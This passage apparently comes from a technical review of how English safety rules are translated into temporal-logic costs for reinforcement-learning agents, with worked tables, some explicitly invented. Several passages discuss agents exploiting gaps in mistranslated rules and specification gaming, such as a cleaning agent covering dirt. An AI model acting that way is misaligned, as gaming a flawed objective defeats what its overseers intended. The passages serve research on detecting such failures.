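It is hard to tell from these scores how well translators handle prohibitions. The papers on VLTL-Bench, GinSign, NeuroNL2LTL and LTLGuard do not report how many of their test sentences are prohibitions, and neither do Newcomb and Ochoa or Aruta and colleagues. Andresel and colleagues come closest to doing so, describing their 70 sentences as mostly safety and response requirements. In Lang2LTL, four of the 15 formula patterns are prohibitions, though the share of sentences that are prohibitions may differ.

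Counting temporal operators doesn't show how many rules in a dataset are prohibitions. Aruta and colleagues balanced their data so that X (next), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until) each appear between 586 and 598 times. But G appears both in "always keep the light on" and in "never enter the hazard", and only the second is a prohibition.

In VLTL-Bench's search-and-rescue scenario, "stay away from the active gas leak" becomes the proposition avoid(active_gas_leak), without a negation (¬). English and colleagues chose this form to test whether translators can distinguish an action called "avoid" from a logical ban. But a good score on such sentences doesn't show that a translator can write G ¬gas_leak. Someone would also still have to program a detector for "avoiding".

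These papers also don't weight errors by the harm they would permit. Suppose two translators each get 90 out of 100 prohibitions right. The first translator's ten errors all resemble G ¬water, which keeps the agent out of water even when the rule allows it. The second translator's errors all resemble G(grass → ¬X water), which lets the agent enter water after a single step on plain ground. Both translators score 90%, although only the second one's errors would let the agent break the intended rules.

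A benchmark with reference formulas could use Spot's one-way checks to report how many wrong translations are too strict, how many are too loose, and how many are both because they forbid some permitted behaviour and permit some forbidden behaviour. This would still count a rule about puddles the same as a rule about lava, so the designer would also have to decide how serious each violation is.

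## Separating translation errors from execution errors

Suppose a rule forbids stepping onto water after grass, and a trained agent does so 2.1 times per episode. The translation may be wrong, so that the agent isn't penalized for some of these steps. The translation may also be right, but the training too short or the budget high enough to allow that many violations. The violation rate is consistent with all three explanations, which have different remedies. A wrong translation needs correcting, short training needs extending, and a high budget needs lowering.

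The figure may also be too low, because a designer who counts violations with the translated rule will miss violations of the original rule that the translation doesn't cover.

### Three measurements

A benchmark usually comes with a correct cost function for each rule, called the true cost. A system builds the translated cost from the English sentence. A designer can separate translation errors from execution errors by training one agent on each cost and taking three measurements. The results in this table are invented.

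| Measurement | Agent trained on | Violations counted with | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | True cost | True cost | 0.4 |
| Recorded | Translated cost | Translated cost | 0.3 |
| Actual | Translated cost | True cost | 2.1 |

The recorded and actual figures describe the same agent in the same episodes. Two differences follow:

- violations added by translation = actual − baseline = 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7
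- hidden violations = actual − recorded = 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8

If the budget is 0.5, the agent trained on the translated cost breaks the rule about five times as often as the baseline agent, although it appears to meet the budget and to be slightly safer. More training is unlikely to help, because a Lagrangian multiplier falls whenever the recorded cost is under budget.

The baseline of 0.4 is the number of violations that remain when the cost is correct. Both agents need the same algorithm, budget, maps and amount of training for a fair comparison. The counts should also be raw violations, without discounts or warning costs. Yang and colleagues' score, the average cost above the limit, would be unsuitable. With a limit of five, an agent that averages one visit and an agent that averages four both score zero, so the three added visits would not affect the score.

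Other combinations of results suggest other problems. These numbers are invented too.

| Baseline | Recorded | Actual | Added | Hidden | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0 | The translation is right, and the agent needs better training or a smaller budget |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0 | The translated cost counts every violation but is hard to learn from, perhaps because it arrives only at the end of the episode |
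| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | The translated cost is too strict |

When there are hidden violations, the designer can find out whether the formula or the labels are at fault without training another agent. It is enough to save the agent's episodes and recount the violations with each combination of formula and labels. For the agent with 2.1 actual violations, the invented results might be:

| Formula | Labels | Violations per episode |
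|---|---|---|
| Translated | From the detector | 0.3 |
| Translated | Correct | 0.4 |
| Correct | From the detector | 1.9 |
| Correct | Correct | 2.1 |

Correcting the labels alone reveals only 0.1 more violations, while correcting the formula alone reveals 1.6 more. The designer should start with the formula.

### Published runs with true and predicted costs

Several studies of English safety rules supply two of the three measurements.

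| Study | Baseline | Recorded | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (POLCO) | Partly, in a test with correct maps of forbidden tiles | Not reported | Yes |
| Lou and colleagues (PPO-CP) | Yes | Not reported, but they give the predictor's precision and recall | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues (TTCT) | Yes | Not reported | Apparently |

#### POLCO with a perfect interpreter

Yang and colleagues tested how much each part of POLCO's policy network contributed. To exclude the interpreter's mistakes, they gave the policy the true map of forbidden tiles and the true limit. The complete policy exceeded its limit by close to zero, which suggests that it makes few execution errors in the grid when it has the right information.

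"Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints" does not directly compare the agent given correct maps with one that used predicted maps, so the interpreter's share of the violations is unknown. Such a comparison would be imperfect because POLCO's policy takes the map as an input, so a correct map improves both what the agent perceives and the cost it learns from.

#### PPO-CP and false alarms

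Lou and colleagues make a cleaner comparison because their PPO-CP and PPO-Lagrangian agents have the same network and settings and receive the rule through the same language model. PPO-CP learns from predicted costs, while PPO-Lagrangian learns from true ones. The researchers ran each method four times on two grid layouts and in three robot arenas with 8, 16 and 24 hazards.

PPO-CP's policies were about as safe as those trained on true costs, and on some tasks they committed fewer violations, so the number of violations added by translation was sometimes negative. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made the agent more cautious, but they did not test this explanation.

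Their predictor also shows a weakness in the measure of hidden violations. For every 100 real violations, it missed about 2 and raised about 11 false alarms. If those rates held for the trained agent, the predictor would record 109 violations for every 100 real ones, and the measure would give −9 hidden violations even though 2 were missed. A designer should therefore count misses and false alarms separately at each step.

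In another test, Lou and colleagues replaced the pretrained model that computes the embeddings with an LSTM, an older type of network, which they trained on the same pairs of rules. The agent performed very well with true costs, but training collapsed with predicted costs. The policy received the rule through an LSTM in both cases, so the LSTM's embeddings were good enough for the policy to identify the rule but not for predicting costs. A violation count from the collapsed run alone could not have shown which of these two uses had failed.

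#### TTCT and warning costs

Dong and colleagues report up to four times fewer violations with predicted costs than with true ones. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent broke its rule. The last two columns show how many percentage points translation added to that share, with and without the small costs that TTCT assigns before a violation.

| Environment and algorithm | Trained on true cost | Trained with TTCT | Added, with step costs | Added, without step costs |
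|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | −33 | −5 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | −12 | +12 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | −10 | −15 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% | −7 | +9 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 35% | 11% | −24 | −6 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% | 10% | −31 | −18 |

With step costs, agents trained on the predicted cost had fewer violations than agents trained on the true cost in all six comparisons, by an average of 19.5 points. Without step costs, the average difference fell to about 4 points, and the agent trained on the true cost was safer in two comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the step costs, which warn the agent before a violation.

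The agents trained on the true cost had no such warnings. They received a single cost when they broke the rule, and the episode ended there. Under the grass-and-water rule, such an agent has to learn that stepping onto grass many moves earlier made the water dangerous.

The reduction from 41% to 10% also starts from a weak baseline. An agent trained with ordinary PPO, which ignores the rules, broke them in 32% of episodes in the same environment. The FOCOPS agent did no better even though it had the correct cost, so its violations are mostly execution errors. A fairer baseline would add warnings computed from the correct rule, such as the potentials that Quint and colleagues proposed.

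Dong and colleagues also do not make fully clear how they scored the TTCT agents. They write that runs with predicted costs do not use the hand-written checking functions. This presumably refers to training, since the comparison makes sense only if the same functions score both agents. If they used TTCT to score its own agents, the figures would count only the violations TTCT recorded and could not show that those agents were safer.

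### How a wrong cost can produce a safer agent

False alarms can reduce real violations by using up part of the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.5 per episode, and an agent trained on the true cost uses all of it on real violations. A second agent learns from a translated cost that also counts 0.3 unavoidable false alarms per episode, so it can commit only 0.2 real violations within the same budget. The difference attributed to translation is then −0.3 violations per episode, and it results from the translation's errors.

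A margin around a hazard, like the one Xue and colleagues build into PROCO's cost code, has a similar effect. An agent trained on such a cost can make a small mistake without breaking the intended rule.

A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the translation is correct, and it can even hide a serious omission. Suppose a rule bans contact with both vases and pillars, but the translated cost has a wide margin around vases and ignores pillars. The numbers in this invented example are average contacts per episode.

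| Hazard | Baseline | Actual | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vases | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Pillars | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The total falls even though the agent hits pillars three times as often. Breaking the results down by hazard and by type of rule makes such omissions easier to find. Dong and colleagues did part of this for CPPO-PID by tracking three types of rule separately. The agents trained with TTCT broke each type less often than those trained on the true cost.

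Results should include reward as well as violations, because an agent that barely moves will rarely break a rule. In five of Dong and colleagues' six comparisons, the two agents earned almost the same reward. In the sixth, which used FOCOPS with the robot, the agent trained on the true cost earned less (−0.63 against 0.02), which is another sign that its training had gone badly.

### Lang2LTL's robot trial

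Execution errors complicate all of these comparisons. Researchers can remove most of these errors by replacing the learned policy with a planner, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested Lang2LTL on a four-legged robot in two indoor environments. The planner, AP-MDP, takes a formula and a map with named landmarks. It computes a route that satisfies the formula, or stops the robot if none exists.

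Liu and colleagues write that the robot could follow 52 commands. Their appendix lists 58, so 52 is the number that Lang2LTL translated correctly:

| Result | Commands |
|---|---|
| Correct translation, and the robot carried out the command | 40 |
| Correct translation, and the robot stopped because the command was impossible | 12 |
| Wrong translation | 6 |
| Total | 58 |

The success rate was therefore about 90%. The appendix does not explain who wrote the commands or how the researchers chose them, so this rate may not apply to other users' commands.

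Liu and colleagues trace all six failures to the translation into a lifted formula. They can do this because the planner guarantees that its route satisfies the formula it receives. Of the three measurements, the baseline and recorded violations should both be zero, so any actual violation comes from the translation. This holds only if the map is accurate and the robot follows its route.

A learned policy has no such guarantee. It can break a correctly translated rule because it was trained too little, has never seen a similar map or has a budget above zero. It can also obey the intended rule by chance under a wrong formula, for example because its usual route passes no water. The designer needs the baseline to estimate how much of the agent's behaviour is due to such causes.

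#### What counted as impossible

Some of the 12 impossible commands, such as "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter", contradict themselves. Others, such as finding the kitchen counter while avoiding the doorway, seem impossible only because of the layout.

Two commands are more ambiguous. One tells the robot not to go to the wooden desk until it has visited the bookshelf, and not to go to the bookshelf until it has visited the desk. If this is a pure prohibition, expressed with weak until, the robot can obey it by staying away from both. If the robot also has to reach one of them, the command is impossible to obey. Liu and colleagues count stopping as correct, so they seem to have intended the stronger reading. The planner's guarantee covers only the formula, so it can't be used to determine which reading is right.

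#### Comparison with Code as Policies

Liu and colleagues gave the same commands to Code as Policies, a 2022 method in which a language model writes Python code to control the robot. They also gave it functions for travelling to a landmark and for avoiding certain places on the way, whereas Lang2LTL's planner had to build routes from single moves between neighbouring points on the map.

Lang2LTL translated 52 of 58 commands correctly. Code as Policies produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of those 52, but comparing the systems on only those commands favours Lang2LTL because it excludes all of Lang2LTL's failures. Across all 58 commands, Code as Policies succeeded on 25, or 43%, which is still much worse than Lang2LTL.

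The difference was clearest for rules about order. Five of the 58 commands forbid the robot from going to one place after it has visited another, as the grass-and-water rule does. In one, the robot has to avoid the white table after going to the counter. Lang2LTL handled all five correctly, including two that were impossible to carry out. Code as Policies misinterpreted three and, for the other two, produced code that would not run.

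These failures are harder to trace than Lang2LTL's. The Python program combines the interpretation of the rule with the plan for carrying it out, so there is no separate formula to compare with the intended one.

#### Using a planner to test a translated rule

A planner can also help with reinforcement learning if the environment is small. HazardWorld's grid has at most 121 tiles inside its outer walls, and the agent's moves are deterministic. For the grass-and-water rule, the planner must track the agent's position and direction, which of three objects it has collected, and one of three automaton states. That gives at most 121 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 11,616 combinations, which a computer can search exhaustively.

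The designer can use the planner to find the highest-reward route under the translated rule, then check that route against the true cost. A violation must come from the translation, because no training took place. A route without violations is only weak evidence that the translation is correct, since the best route on that map may avoid the hazard anyway. The test therefore needs many maps, including some on which breaking the intended rule would increase the reward.

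### Controls

#### Several training runs

Measuring added violations means comparing two separately trained agents, so luck in either training run can change the result. In Dong and colleagues' grid, the FOCOPS agent trained with TTCT broke its rule 10 percentage points less often than the one trained on the true cost, but the standard deviations were 20 and 12 points, so the difference could easily be chance. For PPO-Lagrangian, the gap was 33 points, with standard deviations of 8 and 7, which is much more convincing. Yang and colleagues give no error bars, so small differences in their results are hard to judge.

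Hidden violations are less sensitive to chance because both counts come from the same episodes. They can still vary between runs, since one agent may find a gap in the translated cost function that another misses. A designer should report the results of each run as well as the average.

#### New wordings

If the test sentences also appear in the translator's training data, the measured number of added violations will probably be too low. The robot trial suggests how much wording can matter. Lang2LTL correctly translated all 26 commands that used "in addition" but failed on all three that used "additionally". Two of these commands are nearly the same, since both set a minimum number of visits to the front desk and allow at most one visit to the staircase. Lang2LTL correctly translated the one that requires at least two front-desk visits and uses "in addition", but failed on the one that requires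 at least four and uses "additionally".

The number of visits also changed, so the connecting word may not be the cause. Before the trial, Liu and colleagues trained the translator on 120,000 additional examples, made by joining pairs of commands with "and" or "or". They suggest the translator had overfitted to some of its training sentences. Testing several wordings of the same rule, with the number of visits unchanged, would separate the effect of the wording from that of the number of visits.

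When the policy also receives the sentence, as in PPO-CP, new wording can cause errors in the policy as well as in the cost predictor. The baseline agent should therefore receive the same new sentences. Otherwise, the designer may blame the translated cost for errors that come from the policy's response to the new wording.

#### The labelling function by itself

The designer should compare the detector's labels with the correct labels on two sets of episodes, one from an agent moving at random and one from the trained agent. Recall may be much lower on the trained agent's episodes, as in the earlier example of the shaded pond.

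#### An agent trained on reward alone

An agent trained on reward alone shows whether the test gives agents any reason to break the rule. On one of Lou and colleagues' grid layouts, PPO-CP and PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than ordinary PPO. The researchers explain that finishing quickly reduces violations and raises the reward, which shrinks over time. When safety and reward go together this closely, an agent may behave safely even if its translated cost is poor. If the agent trained on reward alone rarely breaks the rule, the test provides little evidence about the translation.

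### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have run the full design on English safety rules for reinforcement-learning agents. The closest, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), reports both true and learned costs for its agents, alongside results for an agent trained on the true cost. But the learned costs come from people's judgments about pairs of episodes and about whether each episode is safe, so it does not test translation from English.

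Li and colleagues criticise the common practice of judging a cost model only by the accuracy of its predictions, without checking what an agent learns from it. They show that a model can rank every episode correctly, and separate all the safe episodes from the unsafe ones, yet still lead to a dangerous policy. An invented example with ten episodes and a budget of 1 shows how:

| | Nine episodes | One episode | Average cost |
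|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 each | 20 | 2.0 |
| Learned cost | 0 each | 5 | 0.5 |

The learned cost and the true cost put the same episode above the budget of 1, so the learned cost classifies all ten episodes correctly. But the average learned cost is within budget, while the average true cost is twice the budget, so training on the learned cost would treat the policy as safe.

Li and colleagues argue that a few rare episodes often have very high costs because one accident can lead to others, as when a robot hits an obstacle and stays in a dangerous position. A standard preference model tends to underestimate the costs of these episodes. Their remedy, a dead zone, trains the model to assign unsafe episodes costs well above the safety threshold instead of just above it. They prove that this gives unsafe episodes higher learned costs than the standard method does. The proof does not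 show that the new costs are accurate, so a dead zone that is too wide could make the agent overcautious.

*SENTINEL* (2025) separates the stages for a different type of agent, one that uses a large pretrained model to plan household tasks. It evaluates safety at three levels: the translation of constraints such as "do not use the microwave" into temporal logic, the agent's high-level plan, and its actions in simulation. If the formula is correct and the plan satisfies it, but the actions violate it, the error is in execution.

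This approach can locate an error in an existing agent, but it does not measure how a wrong formula changes what an agent learns. Measuring that requires training a second agent on the true cost.

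## When a wrong translation goes unnoticed

Without a true cost for comparison, a designer sees only the reward and the recorded cost, and both can look normal even when the translation is wrong. For example, the grass-and-water rule could be mistranslated as G(grass → X ¬water), which forbids water only on the step right after grass, or as ¬water W grass, which reverses the order and forbids water until the agent has touched grass.

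| Formula | plain, grass, plain, water, water, goal | plain, water, water, grass, plain, goal |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule: G(grass → G ¬water) | Violated | Satisfied |
| Next step only: G(grass → X ¬water) | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Reversed: ¬water W grass | Satisfied | Violated |

The middle column is the six-step trace from the introduction. The agent is on grass at step 2 and on plain ground at step 3, which is enough to satisfy the next-step formula. The reversed formula bans water only before step 2, when the agent is on plain ground. Both formulas give a cost of zero, although the agent is in water at steps 4 and 5. In the last column, the agent enters the water before it touches any grass. The intended rule permits this, but the reversed formula records a violation.

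Training on the reversed formula can make a safe agent unsafe. Suppose the agent starts on plain ground with a stream between it and the goal, and each episode with a violation has a cost of 1.

| Route | Reward | Cost under the reversed formula | Cost under the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wade straight across | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Step on grass, then wade | 9.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Use the bridge | 6 | 0 | 0 |

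An agent trained on reward alone wades straight across and never breaks the intended rule. With the reversed formula and a budget of 0.1, the best policy breaks the intended rule in 90% of episodes by stepping on grass first. Its recorded cost is still exactly on budget, and its average reward is 9.55.

### What each kind of error looks like in training

Some wrong translations are easier to detect from training results than others. In these examples, no tile is both grass and water, and every episode starts on plain ground.

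| Effect of the error | Example | Recorded cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits too much | G(grass → X ¬water) | Falls within budget | As high as under the correct rule, or higher |
| Forbids too much | G ¬water | Falls within budget if there is a dry route | Lower wherever the best permitted route crosses water |
| Forbids everything | G(grass ∧ G ¬water) | A violation in every episode | Unpredictable |
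| Forbids nothing | G(grass → F ¬water) | Zero from the first episode | The same as with no rule |
| Protects the wrong object | G(grass → G ¬lava) | Starts high and falls | Slightly lower near lava |

A wrong formula is easiest to notice when the agent breaks it whatever it does, because the recorded cost never improves. For example, G(grass ∧ G ¬water) has "and" in place of "if … then", so it requires the agent to be on grass at every step, and the agent breaks it at step 1. Spot would not flag this formula as contradictory, because an agent that spent the whole episode on grass would satisfy it.

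A formula that forbids nothing can also be noticed, though less easily. For example, G(grass → F ¬water) is always true because an agent on grass is off the water at that moment. Its cost is therefore zero from the first episode, which is suspicious because an untrained agent acts at random and should break most rules now and then. A designer who looks only at the final result would see a perfect score and miss this.

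When a translated rule forbids too much, the agent still obeys the intended rule but earns less reward. A designer can see this loss but may accept it as necessary for safety. In some environments the error also makes runs fail, for example when the only way to the goal crosses water that the translated rule wrongly forbids.

Forbidding the wrong object may be the hardest translation error to spot from training curves. If the user was worried about water but the rule was translated as G(grass → G ¬lava), the agent starts with many recorded violations and gradually learns to avoid lava. The cost curve therefore has the same shape as in a successful run.

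The error in the next-step formula is almost as hard to spot. An untrained agent sometimes steps directly from grass into water, so the recorded cost starts above zero and training reduces it. The trained agent avoids the cost by taking one step on plain ground between the grass and the water.

Some formulas have two of these effects at once. The reversed formula permits water after grass and forbids it before grass, so the recorded cost changes with the agent's behaviour, but it falls when the agent changes its behaviour in the wrong way.

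### The falling multiplier

A Lagrangian algorithm cannot correct a rule that permits too much, because each update changes the multiplier λ by α(Ĉ − κ), and the measured cost Ĉ includes only recorded violations. Suppose an agent under the next-step formula has learned to take one plain step between grass and water, so Ĉ is zero. With a step size α of 2 and a budget κ of 0.1, each update lowers λ by 0.2 until it reaches 0. If λ starts at 1.3, this takes seven updates, and the agent then learns from reward alone.

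A larger multiplier λ would not have helped much. If wading after grass adds 1.2 to the reward and has a cost of 0, its net value to the agent is 1.2 − λ × 0 = 1.2 for any λ. A high λ can give some accidental protection, which weakens as λ falls, because a neural network that learns to avoid water directly beside grass may also avoid water a few tiles away.

The same applies to learned cost predictors. Lou and colleagues update the multiplier in PPO-CP from predicted costs, so a violation that the predictor misses doesn't affect the multiplier. Without fine-tuning, their predictor detected 86.6% of violations. If it missed the rest at random and raised no false alarms, an agent with a budget of 0.1 could commit 0.1 / 0.866 ≈ 0.115 real violations per episode, only slightly over budget. But if all the misses involved one kind of violation, as with the shaded pond, the budget would not limit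 that kind.

### When the agent has a reason to use the gap

A translation that omits part of a safety rule does harm only if the agent enters the states it should have forbidden. When those states offer no extra reward, the agent has no reason to enter them, and a wrong translation may produce the same behaviour as a correct one. For example, if the rule is to avoid water, and water slows the agent down and never lies on the way to anything valuable, even a formula that forbids nothing will be harmless.

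Many tasks do reward shortcuts, however. In Lou and colleagues' version of the HazardWorld grid, the three objects are worth 1, 2 and 3 at the start of an episode, and each loses 90% of its value by the limit of 300 steps. A shortcut that saves 10 steps before the agent has collected anything is therefore worth

0.9 × (1 + 2 + 3) × 10 / 300 = 0.18

With a correct cost of 1 per violation, any multiplier above 0.18 makes the penalty larger than the reward gained from this shortcut. If the translated rule misses the violation, there is no penalty, so the agent gains from the shortcut at every multiplier. The gain is small, but training can pick up small gains that recur in thousands of episodes.

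A harmless gap in a translation can become harmful when the task changes. An agent may train for months in a garden where everything it needs is on the near side of the stream. If the owner then moves the charging station to the far side and training continues, the agent can earn more reward by wading after grass. The formula and its record of zero violations haven't changed, so the designer has no obvious reason to check them again.

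### Valid but wrong formulas in spacecraft requirements

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* uses the term "silent failures" for formulas that have valid syntax but the wrong meaning. The term is broader than "silent safety failure" because it includes formulas that are too strict and does not involve an agent.

The researchers collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. One turns the solar panels or the craft itself towards the Sun, and the other controls thrusters and fuel. The sentences averaged 43.7 tokens, compared with 15.3 in academic benchmarks, and 63.2% had at least two layers of nesting, compared with 9.8% in the benchmarks.

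Two annotators from a team of two aerospace engineers and three formal verification researchers independently wrote a reference formula for each requirement. The experts discussed any differences, and a senior engineer reviewed the final formulas. The researchers left out requirements with exact time limits, which LTL can't express. A translation counted as correct only if two experts agreed that it meant the same as the reference.

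The table shows numbers of formulas, calculated from the published percentages. Req2LTL is the researchers' own system. In it, a language model breaks the sentence into a tree of conditions, and a program converts the tree into LTL by fixed rules.

| Translator | Valid syntax | Correct | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 98 | 39 | 59 |
| GPT-4o alone | 100 | 49 | 51 |
| GPT-4o with NL2TL's prompts | 106 | 73 | 33 |
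| GPT-4o with Req2LTL, no structural checks | 101 | 95 | 6 |
| GPT-4o with Req2LTL | 112 | 99 | 13 |

When GPT-4o worked alone, just over half of its valid formulas were wrong. It included 98.5% of the right propositions, so a reader who checked only for those would have approved most of the formulas.

The last two rows show a side effect of checking syntax. Req2LTL's structural checks made 11 more formulas valid but only 4 more correct, so the number of valid but wrong formulas rose from 6 to 13. Andresel and colleagues found a larger effect with Mistral-Nemo-12B, another small model they tested for LTLGuard. Adding the grammar to the prompt and constraining the decoding raised the number of valid formulas from 36 to 60 out of 70, but the number of correct ones fell from 22 to 19, so valid but wrong formulas rose from 14 to 41. Without these aids, a parser would have rejected many of the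 bad translations.

#### "Unless" read as "and not"

One requirement concerns a craft that computes its angles with two navigation modules. The input angle must be a weighted average of the two modules' readings, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula and GPT-4o's version, with shorter names, are:

- Reference: G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))
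- GPT-4o: G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)

Once the reference formula requires the average, it keeps requiring it until one of the two exits occurs. GPT-4o's formula checks each step separately and requires the average only while the craft is in dual mode. If dual mode ends for some other reason, such as a fault in both modules, GPT-4o's formula stops requiring the average at once, while the reference still requires it. Every trace that satisfies the reference also satisfies GPT-4o's formula, so the only error is that GPT-4o's formula permits traces the reference forbids.

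The difference between the two formulas may have little practical effect here. If dual mode always lasts until one of the exits, both require the average at the same steps. The only remaining difference is that the reference formula uses strong until, which also requires an exit to happen eventually, while the original sentence does not.

The same misreading would be much worse in a rule about grass, because being on grass is a passing event. Take the rule "once you have walked on grass, stay off the water unless someone has cleaned you":

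- Correct: G(grass → (¬water W cleaned))
- Misread: G((grass ∧ ¬cleaned) → ¬water)

The misread formula bans water only at steps when the agent is on grass. No tile is both, so the formula forbids nothing.

In the study's other main example, GPT-4o's formula is too strict rather than too loose. A navigation mode must eventually produce one of four outputs, but the formula requires the output immediately. The study does not report how many of the wrong formulas were too strict and how many were too loose.

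Req2LTL translated one requirement too loosely. The craft had to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command, but Req2LTL used F (eventually), which allows any delay, where the experts wanted X (at the next step). A monitor for the F version can never report a violation while the craft is running, because the adjustment might still come.

### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

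Newcomb and Ochoa tested six models from 2025, newer than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 (both from 2024), and recorded why each wrong formula was wrong. About 115 of the 450 formulas were wrong, but only two had incorrect syntax. Twenty-three could be true even when the system violated the requirement, and 32 left out part of the requirement. These counts cannot be added to get the number of formulas that permit too much, because the categories overlap and leaving out an exception can make a rule stricter.

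The requirement that caused the most trouble allows a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. GPT-5 mini translated it as

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that an automatic mode is active and p that the override is permitted. If e or h holds, the "if" part is false and the whole statement is true, whether or not the system permits the override. The formula covers the cases where the override is allowed and leaves the forbidden ones unconstrained. Across the six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct, and four models got it wrong all five times. Asking such a model again and comparing its answers would not have helped.

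Translations of a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk, while everyone else may only listen, had a success rate of 27%. Many formulas covered only the caller or only the listeners. The requirement is short, but it depends on a contrast between roles. Such contrasts are common in safety rules, as are exceptions.

### What nobody has measured

These studies establish that wrong formulas often pass automatic checks, and most of *NeuroNL2LTL*'s wrong formulas did so too. They do not establish how often such formulas lead to unsafe agents. For a single rule, that depends on a chain of probabilities:

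P(wrong) × P(too loose, if wrong) × P(agent uses the gap, if too loose) × P(nobody notices, if it does)

For Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements, the first factor ranged from 17% for GPT 5.2 to 37% for GPT-5 mini. The second was at least about 20%, based on the 23 formulas that could miss a violation. No study appears to have measured the last two factors for translated safety rules. The figures for the first two come from software documents, and a robot owner's rules may be easier or harder to translate.

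There also appears to be no published experiment that trains agents on mistranslated formulas and scores them on the intended rules. The closest is Lou and colleagues' test on the winding path through lava, where cutting across saves many steps and gives the agent a strong reason to exploit any gap. Removing the step that condenses the rule roughly doubled real violations but left the reward about the same, so the problem could not be detected from the reward. The paper does not report how many violations the predictor recorded in these runs, so it is unclear whether the recorded cost would have revealed the problem.

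*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a similar design for rewards. A cleaning agent learns from a proxy reward, which it can raise by covering dirt or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. The researchers assign a cost to both behaviors and check the agent's results against a true objective that it never receives during training. In an early version, new data overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory without warning, and performance on the true objective then fell back towards that of an agent trained without the cost. The same check would work for safety rules, with a mistranslated formula in place of the proxy.

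One obstacle to catching a wrong translation is the lack of correct formulas to compare it with. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that in a new domain the only formal description of a rule is usually the one being tested. It adds that agent safety does not yet have benchmarks at scale with verified formulas and traces that determine whether a translation is right.

Researchers often rely on indirect signs of correctness. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which examines requirements for dialysis machines, checks whether formulas are consistent, whether they react to small changes, and whether translating them back gives a similar sentence. The paper acknowledges that a formula can pass some of these tests and still miss part of the meaning. Its method describes only the current state, so it can only approximate a requirement that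 a blood pump "stops and remains stopped". It misses the word "remains", which is also the difference between the grass-and-water rule and the next-step formula.

### Reasons the danger may be smaller

Translations also often err towards caution, and learned cost predictors seem to raise false alarms more often than they miss violations. PPO-CP's fine-tuned predictor raised several false alarms for every violation it missed. For TTCT, the precision and recall that Dong and colleagues report imply about 23 false alarms and 2 misses for every 100 real violations. Xue and colleagues deliberately ask the language model for a cost function stricter than the rule. Agents trained on such costs may lose reward, but they are less likely to break the intended rule.

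Dong and colleagues' agents even broke their rules less often than agents trained on the true cost. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of TTCT's warning costs and partly because the environment ends the episode as soon as the agent breaks the intended rule, whatever TTCT predicts. An agent that commits a violation TTCT misses still loses all the reward it could have collected afterwards, so it learns part of the correct rule from the environment. A real robot that broke the rule by wading after crossing grass would not be stopped in this way.

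An agent can also achieve low cost by doing very little. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds signals from a vision-language model to a PPO-Lagrangian agent in the driving simulator MetaDrive. At the hardest level, catastrophes fell from 31.6% to 19.4% of episodes. But 28.6% of episodes with the signals had zero cost and very low reward, compared with 5.2% without them, and the paper suggests that passive driving may explain part of the gain. At the easiest level, catastrophes rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. A designer who tested only the hardest level could have concluded that the signals made driving safer.

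A stronger reason for optimism is that people can watch the agent. If a trained agent breaks the intended rule in 30% of episodes, someone who watches ten of them has a 97% chance of seeing a violation. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue for having language models write reward functions, but they concede that the results can be "plausible-sounding but incorrect or unsafe" and recommend extensive testing in simulation. Their opening example is a robot that earns points by picking up and dropping the same screw, which anyone watching would recognise as a mistake.

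Violations of a safety rule can be hard to recognise because the agent may just look efficient. An observer will see nothing wrong with the agent wading through a stream unless they remember that it crossed grass a minute earlier. Catching the violation also takes a person or a program with the correct rule, since a monitor built from the wrong formula will miss the same violations in testing as in training. Some translation errors matter only in rare situations. If the stream blocks the way on one map in 200, and the agent wades after crossing grass only on those maps, ten test episodes have about a 5% chance of showing the violation.

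## Checking a new rule when no correct formula is available

A designer who translates a new rule usually has no reference formula to compare the translation with, but can still run several weaker checks. The two wrong formulas from the previous section show what each check can detect. The next-step formula, G(grass → X ¬water), bans water only on the step right after grass. The reversed formula, ¬water W grass, bans water until the agent has touched grass.

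| Check, in the order to run them | Next-step formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability and vacuity | Passes | Passes |
| Questions about short traces | Fails on a few traces | Fails on most traces |
| Translation back into English | May pass | Should fail |
| Comparison of several translations | Fails only if another translation differs | Fails only if another translation differs |
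| Independent monitor, after training | Fails if the agent waits a step before wading | Fails if the agent wades after grass |

### Satisfiability and vacuity

The first two checks are automatic. A satisfiability check tests whether any trace satisfies the formula. A vacuity check looks for parts of the formula that make no difference, by replacing each part with "true" or "false" and testing whether the same traces satisfy the result.

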